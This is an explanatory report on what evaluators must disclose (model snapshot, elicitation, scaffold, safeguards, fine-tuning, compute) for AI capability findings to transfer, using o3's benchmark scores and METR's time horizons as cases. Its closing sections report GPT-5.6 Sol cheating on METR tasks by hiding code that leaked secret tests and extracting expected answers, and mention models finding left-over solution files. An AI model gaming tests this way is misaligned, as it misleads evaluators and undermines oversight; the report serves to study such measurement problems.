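# Reporting Details Needed to Judge Whether AI Capability Findings Transfer

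## What a capability finding says, and what is needed to apply it to another system

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or simulated break-ins, and scores its performance. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that read and write text in small units called tokens. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical values, called weights, that a developer sets during training. A capability finding is a reported result about what a system can or cannot do on a stated task. Developers and regulators use such findings to decide whether a model is safe to release, and companies use them to decide whether a model can take over a piece of work.

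People who use a capability finding usually care about a system other than the exact one tested. They may want to know about the model that has since replaced it, a cheaper model from the same developer, or what a criminal could do with the tested model after removing its protections. Transfer means applying a finding about one system in one set-up to another system or set-up. Whether this is sound depends on details of the test, and evaluators have no settled convention for reporting them. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

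### An invented study

Suppose a research group tests a model, M, on 50 hacking tasks. In each task, M is given the source code of a program with a security flaw and must write an input that makes the program reveal a secret. M has no tools, so it cannot run the program. The group uses the public version of M, sends each task with a default prompt (the instructions that accompany the task), and cuts M off after 4,000 tokens. M solves ten tasks, and the group reports that M scores 20% on hacking.

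Four readers then want to know what the 20% shows about:

- (a) M with tools
- (b) M's successor
- (c) a smaller sibling of M
- (d) M without safeguards

The group tested none of these. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, argue that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers drew out the performance is really only a claim about a testing configuration. It helps to write this down as a function:

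score = *f*(task, configuration)

The configuration is everything about the tested system that can change the result: version, prompts, scaffold, tools, safeguards, fine-tuning and compute. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the task, treated as a mapping from inputs to outputs, from the tested system, described by its "identity conditions" (name, version, whether it is fine-tuned) and its "operational context" (means of access, settings, tools, limits on use).

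The group has measured *f* at one point. To apply the result to a new system, a reader has to list which arguments of the function differ and work out whether each difference raises or lowers the score. The 20% result is a floor for the new system if every difference raises the score, and a ceiling if every difference lowers it. If some raise it and others lower it, the reader also needs to know the sizes of these effects, which a single measurement does not provide.

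### Four transfers

Giving M tools (a) will most likely raise the score. In practice, this means running M in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A scaffold that runs code would let M try an input, see it fail and try another. So 20% is a reasonable floor for M with tools, but it doesn't show how much higher the score would go. The arguments also interact. If the 4,000-token limit stays, the tools may hardly help, because M would run out of tokens after a few attempts.

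With the successor (b), the version changes. New models usually do better than old ones on the same test, so the reader would again expect more than 20%, although a successor with stricter safeguards could refuse more of the hacking tasks and score lower. The size of the improvement is harder to guess than its direction because it also depends on the token limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested successive generations of models with token limits far above the usual ones. They found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, and that tests at one fixed budget can increasingly understate what the newest models can do. A second test at 4,000 tokens might therefore show M and its successor close together even if a test at several million would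 show them far apart.

For a smaller model from the same family (c) in the same set-up, 20% is a rough ceiling. One way to judge how far apart two models are is to compare their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on a scale that puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index covers many subjects, so it is only a loose guide to hacking ability. The ceiling also applies only if the rest of the configuration stays the same. A smaller model with tools and a million tokens might well beat M's 20%, since the tools and extra tokens would raise the score, but the study doesn't show whether they would outweigh the loss from using a smaller model.

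Question (d) concerns safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Safeguards are meant to block hacking, among other things, so some of M's 40 failures may be refusals. If M refused 15 tasks, it solved ten of the 35 it attempted, or 29%, and the study contains no information about whether it could have solved the other 15. A developer can get that information by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing and used for internal testing. However, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, note that versions with safeguards sometimes outscore helpful-only ones, contrary to what one would expect. This suggests that the training that removes refusals can also damage performance.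 If M refused nothing, (d) may be the easiest of the four transfers, since removing the refusals would change little.

### Successes and failures as evidence

Someone worried about misuse wants to know the best score that an attacker could reach. That is the maximum of *f* over every configuration within the attacker's means:

best score = max *f*(task, configuration)

The group's configuration is one of those, so its 20% is a lower bound on the maximum (leaving aside luck in a small sample). The attacker's best score could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so we can't tell whether it is high. If M had scored 90%, *f* would have had the same shape, but we would know that the attacker's best score was at least 90%.

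Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, scaffolds, and generating several answers and keeping the best. UK AISI estimates that such techniques could improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and what its performance would have been with better elicitation. Readers can't determine this gap from a score and can only estimate it from the evaluator's account of the elicitation used. In the invented study, that account is "default prompts".

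A developer that tests its own model before release has the same problem, since it cannot try everything that outsiders will try later. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for offensive hacking, concludes that developers should publish their capability results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions.

In the invented study, each of the ten solved tasks shows that M can do that task in that configuration, even though the prompt was poor. Each of the 40 unsolved tasks has at least five possible explanations: M may have refused, run out of tokens, misread the instructions, needed to run the code, or lacked the ability. Only the last is what "M cannot do this" means. The group could identify the causes of many failures by reading the transcripts, but a reader who has only the 20% score cannot.

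A success can also mislead, because a model may score well by a route that has little to do with the ability under test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that weak performance on grammar tests may come from the demands of the test rather than missing competence, and that high accuracy does not establish competence either if the testers have not controlled for shallow shortcuts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, gives cruder examples from hacking tests, such as models that search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. A success also shows only that something is possible. A model that solves a task once in ten attempts is a concern if an attacker can make ten attempts and check each one,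 but it is of little use to a company that needs the right answer the first time.

These are reasons to check how the task and the scoring worked. Successes and failures still differ as evidence, because a valid success shows the capability even if nothing is reported about elicitation, while a failure is nearly worthless without that information.

A failure can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test is easy compared with what people fear the model could do, and if the report documents a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues use the term "rule out" threshold for a score that would give high confidence that a capability is absent. They illustrate it with a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. Real laboratory work is probably much harder than the test, so a model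 that scores below the novices very likely lacks expert skill. Without documented elicitation, a score below 60% might be due to refusals or a bad prompt, and so could not rule out the capability.

### The six details

The first place to look for details of a developer's own tests of a commercial model is the model report (also called a model card or system card), which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and results. For an academic finding, it is the methods section. Which transfers a reader can judge depends on six details.

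- Version and date. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is one fixed version of a model's weights, and several snapshots can carry the same product name. Without the exact snapshot, a reader cannot tell whether the finding applies to the model now on sale under that name, or how far a successor has moved from it. The date matters because a developer can change a model that it serves online: *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) logged the date of each test of such models, as well as the model's identifier, for that reason.
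- Elicitation effort. If the evaluators do not describe what they tried, nobody can carry a failure over to a user who tries harder.
- Scaffold and tools. Their absence from a report blocks transfer between a model that only answers questions and an agent that acts, in either direction.
- Safeguards. A reader who does not know which safeguards were active, and how often the model refused, cannot move from the public product to a version without them, or back.
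- Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks. A finding about a model as released may not hold for a copy that someone has trained further, and this matters most where anyone can download the weights. The reverse also holds: if the evaluators fine-tuned the model and did not report it, their result may not apply to the model that ordinary users have.
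- Compute budget. The inference budget is the limit on tokens, time, money or attempts that a model may use on a task during a test. Without it, a reader cannot judge transfer to someone who can spend more, or to someone who must spend less.

The six overlap because tools, fine-tuning and a larger budget are all means of elicitation. "Elicitation effort" here therefore covers only the prompts and how much the evaluators searched for a combination that works.

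The budget is the clearest example of why a single score can mislead. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that such a score does not show how much compute the agent had. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, holds everything else fixed and writes the score as *s*(*x*), where *x* is the amount of money, tokens or time used. If *s*(*x*) rises quickly and then goes flat, the score at any reasonable budget is an adequate summary. If it is still rising when the test ends, the score mostly reflects where the evaluator chose to stop. McFadyen and colleagues cite studies in which longer runs made performance worse, so the score does not always rise with the budget.

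### Repeating, comparing and transferring

Reporting serves three different aims, and a report can serve one of them well and another badly.

Repeating a result means running the same test on the same system and getting the same score, give or take chance. This requires the most exhaustive record. The International Network advises evaluators to log the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and every setting. The serving company matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Even with all of this recorded, outputs will vary somewhat from run to run. Outsiders cannot repeat some results, however full the report, because those results involve private versions of models, scaffolds or tests, as McCaslin and colleagues observe.

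Comparing two systems to rank them depends more on keeping test conditions the same than on reporting them in detail. The scoring must always be the same. Whether the prompts should be the same is less clear, and the International Network's guidance says it depends on the purpose. Identical prompts suit a test of how a given prompt works across models, but if a prompt happens to suit one model badly, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do. For compute, McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets over a wide shared range. They add that a fair comparison does not guarantee full elicitation. For example, two models can both score 20% under identical conditions that limit both.

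A reader doesn't need the test code to transfer a result, as they would to repeat it. A sentence saying that M had no tools, 4,000 tokens and its ordinary safeguards is enough to work out the direction of each of the four transfers above. Estimating their size requires testing more than one configuration. Even if the invented study could be repeated exactly, readers would learn almost nothing from it about M with tools. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under major variations, such as different safeguards or different tools, or to state that they ran none. If the group had run the same 50 tasks again with a code-running scaffold and a limit of a million tokens, and had counted the refusals, it would have answered question (a) and narrowed (d) considerably. Questions (b) and (c) would still need a test of the other model, or at least some measure of how much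 it differs from M.

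## Model version and date: OpenAI's o3 before and after release

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The public could not use it yet, but OpenAI was offering it to researchers for "public safety testing", according to the software developer Simon Willison's live notes on the broadcast. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released a model under the same name. It scored far lower on two of the benchmarks from the December announcement.

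### The December scores

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, keeps 100 puzzles semi-private to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on those 100 puzzles with six samples (complete attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had reached 5%.

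The second run used about 172 times as much compute as the first. The runs used 5.7 billion and 33.5 million tokens respectively, or about 56,000 per sample in both, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize did not explain how 1,024 attempts became one answer. It also published dollar costs but has recalculated them twice using the prices of other OpenAI models, so the sample and token counts are a better record of what the runs used.

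FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% in the December demonstration, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. OpenAI ran this test itself. Its announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, but did not explain why they differed, and the higher one became the headline figure.

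### The April scores

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) appeared six days after the release. The released o3 has a setting for reasoning effort (low, medium or high), which controls how long it works on a problem. The model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Correct answers to all seven would have raised the score to 60%.

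At high effort, the model returned answers to 37 puzzles and got about 30 of them (82%) right. ARC Prize left this run off its leaderboard and warned readers not to cite the 82%, because the puzzles that came back first were the ones the model was most likely to solve. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, a range that includes both December scores.

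On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result for the released model. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported the score as about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had claimed.

| Test | Model | Tester | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview, December 2024 | ARC Prize | 6 samples | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview, December 2024 | ARC Prize | 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
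| ARC-AGI-1 | Release, April 2025 | ARC Prize | Low effort | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Release, April 2025 | ARC Prize | Medium effort | 53% |
| FrontierMath | Preview, December 2024 | OpenAI | Undisclosed; 180 problems | Over 25% |
| FrontierMath | Release, April 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's scaffold; 290 problems | About 10% |

ARC Prize's "low compute" label for the six-sample run is not comparable to the released model's "low" effort setting, because the first refers to the number of attempts and the second to the length of each attempt.

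### Weights, compute or problems

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. According to ARC Prize, the release could take images as input, while the preview handled only text, and OpenAI had tuned the release for chat and use in products. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that the level of compute behind the preview was not available in the released version.

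The last difference is that OpenAI had trained the preview on part of ARC-AGI-1 but had not trained the release on it directly. In its December post, ARC Prize described that part as 75% of the public training set. Its April post instead says 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could be read to include test puzzles. The December wording is more specific and probably correct. In December, ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

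Both models faced the same 100-puzzle semi-private set, so different puzzles do not explain the ARC-AGI-1 gap. The weights and the compute both changed, and the published results do not separate their effects. More compute did raise scores when the weights stayed fixed. The preview gained 12 points from 172 times the compute, and the released model gained 12 points between low and medium effort. But no result exists for both models at the same compute. The April post gives costs per task only for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor benchmark, so a reader cannot compare the two models by tokens used. Six samples per puzzle from the released model, at around 56,000 tokens each, would have made a much better comparison with the preview's 75.7%.

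*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's documentation for the first version of the benchmark, gives three possible explanations for why Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath differ from OpenAI's: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more compute at test time, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from a November 2024 version, and Epoch AI used 290 from a February 2025 version.

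The change of problems may have contributed to the gap, but it is probably not the only cause. A quarter of 180 problems is 45, and a tenth of 290 is 29. Suppose the later set kept all the earlier problems except the ten that Epoch AI had made public. Even if the preview had solved all ten, 35 of its solved problems would remain, which is 12% of 290. The new set could therefore account for nearly the whole drop only if a model as good as the preview would have failed every one of the roughly 120 new problems, which seems unlikely.

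The two scores in OpenAI's announcement suggest that compute and scaffold explain the gap. If both came from the same model on the same problems, the set-up alone added at least 15 points, and the released model's 10% is about what the preview scored in the weaker set-up. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a smaller model, o3-mini, that also fits this explanation. OpenAI reported 32% for it, and Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI gave its figure when it released o3-mini, so a change of weights between announcement and release is a less plausible explanation for that gap. This evidence is not proof, because OpenAI did not publish its settings.

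Another possible cause of the gap is OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI explained the terms of that access only after the o3 announcement. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Breaking that agreement could have inflated the December score, but OpenAI had the same access when it built the released model, so a breach would explain the gap only if the problems had influenced the preview more than the release.

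When judging whether a finding transfers, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. A company that bought access to o3 in April because of the 87.5% score got a model that scored 53% at the highest setting ARC Prize could score. A regulator would worry more about the opposite mistake. Someone who tested only the released o3 would have badly underestimated what OpenAI could already do internally four months earlier.

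### Why a product name does not fix a model

ARC Prize's December post calls the tested model "o3" in its title and almost everywhere in its text, and uses "o3-preview" only once, in a remark about costs. The April post uses "o3-preview" throughout, because by then OpenAI had released a different model as "o3". ARC Prize added a notice to the December post that the released version was different, but this didn't help anyone who had already copied the score.

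The same confusion can arise without any announcement. Researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their program send prompts to the provider's servers and specify a model by name. Some names refer to one dated snapshot, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16 and grok-4-0709 in Epoch AI's records. A name without a date, such as "o4-mini", is usually an alias that the provider can switch to a new snapshot without any change in the researcher's code. "We used o4-mini" may therefore refer to different models in May and in November. Epoch AI's records also contain undated names, such as gemini-3-pro-preview, and for those the date of the run is the best clue to which snapshot was tested. Even a label that sounds specific can cover several snapshots, as when UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

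A dated model name should fix the weights, but the provider can still change the hidden instructions it adds to each prompt, the filters, the maximum length of an answer or default settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article about Epoch AI's research, reports that popular testing libraries set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1, and that one model's score on a set of science questions ranged from 74% to 80% depending on such choices. A provider that quietly changed a default could plausibly move a score by a similar amount.

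Servers also fail, and testers have to decide how to score the lost answers. If a request to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed after at least ten retries, Epoch AI marked the problem wrong. This happened on 21 of 290 problems, or 7%, in a test where the model scored 10%. The errors did not recur when Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again later. With xAI's Grok 4, errors affected eight of the 48 hardest problems. Its reported score of 2% on those problems amounts to one correct answer, and partly reflects the state of xAI's network in July 2025 rather than the model's mathematical ability.

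### Checking what an API serves

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host it and sell access to customers, who see only the text that comes back. A host can save money by quantising the weights (storing them at lower numerical precision), which may make the model worse. It could also serve a smaller model under the same name.

Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through a host called Fireworks because it did not want to send private FrontierMath problems to the servers of the model's Chinese developer, DeepSeek. It first ran public benchmarks through both Fireworks and DeepSeek, and the model did equally well through both. But Fireworks' servers failed so often that Epoch AI used only a random 100 problems from the main FrontierMath set and retried them until they all went through. The smaller sample made the score less precise.

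Comparing benchmark scores in this way will expose a crude substitution, but it can easily miss a modest one. Suppose that a model answers about 80% of 200 questions correctly through each of two routes. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.04

or four percentage points. Chance alone will often produce differences of up to eight points, so a host whose version is three points worse would probably pass. Detecting a difference of even two points reliably would take several thousand questions.

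Comparing the answers themselves is more sensitive. The tester runs a reference copy of the weights on their own machines, sends the same prompt many times to both the copy and the API, and compares how often each answer appears. If the copy gives a particular answer in 60% of 200 samples and the API gives it in 40% of 200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions could still get the same benchmark score, in which case the difference may not matter for a capability finding.

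Outsiders have no reference copy of o3 or any other model whose weights are private, so they can check for changes only by comparing current answers with dated answers saved earlier from the same API. A difference shows that something changed, but not whether it was the weights, the hidden instructions or a default setting.

### The minimum report

The date of a result also helps identify which version of the test was used. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly reaching the old one. Its April 2025 result for o3 was produced with about a tenth of today's limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a larger revision in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Both of o3's FrontierMath scores come from the old problem set, so neither is directly comparable with a score from the new one.

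Four facts would let a reader tell which model a finding is about:

- The snapshot identifier, in full and as the tester sent it to the API. If the tester used an alias, the report should give the snapshot that it led to, or say that this is unknown.
- The access route: the developer's own API, a named host, a chat product, or private access that the developer arranged. Epoch AI's note about Fireworks is a good example and takes only a few sentences.
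- The first and last dates of the runs, which can be months before publication. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this detail in their audit of academic papers.
- Whether the tested snapshot is the released one. For a test before release, the tester may have to write "not yet known" and correct the report later, as ARC Prize did. Outsiders cannot compare private weights, so they depend on the developer for the answer. In o3's case, OpenAI's confirmation came with the release, almost four months after the scores.

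## Elicitation effort: METR's measurements of how long AI agents can work alone

People usually cite METR's time horizons when they make claims about how much AI systems can do without supervision. For example, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 can complete tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that engineers, businesspeople and journalists repost METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. A model's time horizon depends partly on how hard METR worked to get good performance out of the model. METR has published a fair amount about that work, though less for some models than for others.

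### From timed tasks to a 50% horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR therefore first needs to know how long the tasks take humans. Its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For the remaining tasks, including most of the longest ones, it uses estimates. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had human times for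 only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time *t*. One way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

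The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent's own running time is usually several times shorter. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

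The human times come from people who had never seen the task before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, which is one reason horizons transfer poorly to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's AI use. At 80% success, models handled research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Better elicitation would not remove all of this gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real research tasks often have neither property.

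### How METR elicits performance

METR first runs the new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold, and fixes failures caused by the setup. It then runs the larger test set, with six attempts per task up to a limit on tokens and time. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a scaffold tuned on particular tasks can gain points on them that it would not gain elsewhere. After the runs, METR checks whether the token limit was high enough and whether the model exploited loopholes in the scoring. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

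METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Triframe prompts the model for advice before each step, generates several possible actions, and carries out the one the model rates highest. Sceptics have asked whether commercial coding tools would do better, since their makers have put so much work into them. In February 2026, METR reported a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. When METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither commercial tool was significantly better or worse.

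METR also checked whether the comparison was fair. It read transcripts of tasks where the commercial tools did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and re-scored those runs. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

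This is good evidence about two models, but other models may be more sensitive. When METR moved to new testing software, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had scored significantly higher on the original tasks under the old software, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. o3's horizon was 94 minutes under the old software and 78 under the new. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by up to 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, but by no more than six for GPT-5.5. Some of the 28 points may be due to tools, because the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two.

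Starace also reports that METR, for its original paper, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less effort on the rest. METR treats the resulting horizons as lower bounds. Uneven effort also affects comparisons, since a model whose scaffold got three weeks of tuning could score higher than a slightly better model whose scaffold got three days. A reader can't tell from a chart of thirty models which ones got more tuning.

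### Spurious and real failures

METR's guidelines for elicitation, which METR (2024) wrote for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on nearly any task. The model refuses on ethical grounds, gives up with most of its tokens left, or never sees the full instructions because the scaffold cut them off.
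- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, for instance.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks makes more mistakes.

Evaluators work on all of these using the development tasks. They stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five causes if new types keep appearing. Before stopping, they must also have eliminated or patched over spurious failures. On the test set, they leave real failures as they are but correct any spurious ones that still occur by repairing the run, repeating it, or counting it as a success.

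In the invented study of model M, the 15 refusals would be spurious failures. Counting them all as successes would raise M's score from 20% to 50%, which is surely too generous, since M solved fewer than a third of the tasks it did attempt. Rerunning the refused tasks with a helpful-only model would be much more informative. METR acknowledges that its procedure can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly label failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss fixable failures.

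Readers can check this sorting only if the evaluators say why runs failed. Under the guidelines, evaluators should read every test run that scored below the maximum and record why it did. Access to the model's reasoning makes this much easier. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the categories work as expected.

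### What the 2024 experiment compared

METR (2024) tried to measure how much difference elicitation effort makes, using a series of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It tested them on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

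The first part of the series kept METR's simplest scaffold and changed the model. The raw version of GPT-4, before any post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant), solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30%. METR gives the gain as 26 points rather than 25, presumably because it rounded the two scores.

The second part kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. METR added a better prompt format, more tools, and finally a reward model, which is a second model trained on human ratings to pick the best of eight actions. The score rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each score has a margin of about six points, so a rough interval for the difference is about zero to 16 points.

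METR writes that the 26 points are comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent. The 26 points came from OpenAI's training, which outsiders with ordinary access cannot repeat. METR's own work on the finished model, which is what most evaluators mean by elicitation, added eight points. The raw model was also a weak starting point, since METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for it. It would therefore be misleading to summarize the comparison as showing that elicitation matters as much as a new generation of model.

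Someone who has test results for an unfinished model and wants to know about the released one should allow for a jump like the 26-point gain. The eight-point gain is a better guide to what users could add to a model that already works well as an agent, but it is still a rough one, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service and left many techniques untried. METR had also picked some tasks because a related model could solve at least a few of them, which may have made the differences between agents look larger.

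Elicitation effort can also lower scores. With GPT-4, two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, scored noticeably lower than METR's simplest agent. An evaluator who used only one of those scaffolds would have understated GPT-4's capabilities.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three horizons from the same runs

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final snapshot, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. METR then ran its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in ReAct.

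METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the figure alone would suggest |
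|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About the same as Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About six times Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Nearly seven working weeks |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

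A reader who saw only the 11.3 hours would conclude that Sol was no better than Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* makes the same comparison and adds that Sol would look less impressive than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But cheating on a task does not show that Sol was unable to solve it honestly, much as a spurious failure does not show inability. The natural remedy would be to close the loophole and run the task again.

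Someone who saw only the 270 hours might give Sol a project that would take a person a month and a half. For a company, this would be the worse mistake, since Sol can't find a hidden answer when nobody has written one yet. The figure is also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

The 71-hour estimate is the least certain of the three, though it might look like a sensible compromise. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The top of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

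The first and last figures are still useful together because the estimate would probably have fallen between them if Sol had made honest attempts instead of cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is what results if Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the 270-hour figure is what results if it would have solved them all. Discarding the runs in which it cheated amounts to assuming that Sol would have done about as well on them as on its other runs at tasks of similar length, which is doubtful if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck.

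METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Elicitation could therefore change Sol's result substantially, but METR's summary does not report a token limit, how much tuning Sol received, or any run with different wording. METR instead based its overall judgement on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion transfers more safely than any of the three horizons, though it relies on scores that OpenAI chose to share.

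### METR's reports since June

METR's next evaluations used other kinds of tasks. On 22 September 2026, METR summarised its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which it had accessed through an API for ten business days. It used five tasks to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, including a version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the summary.

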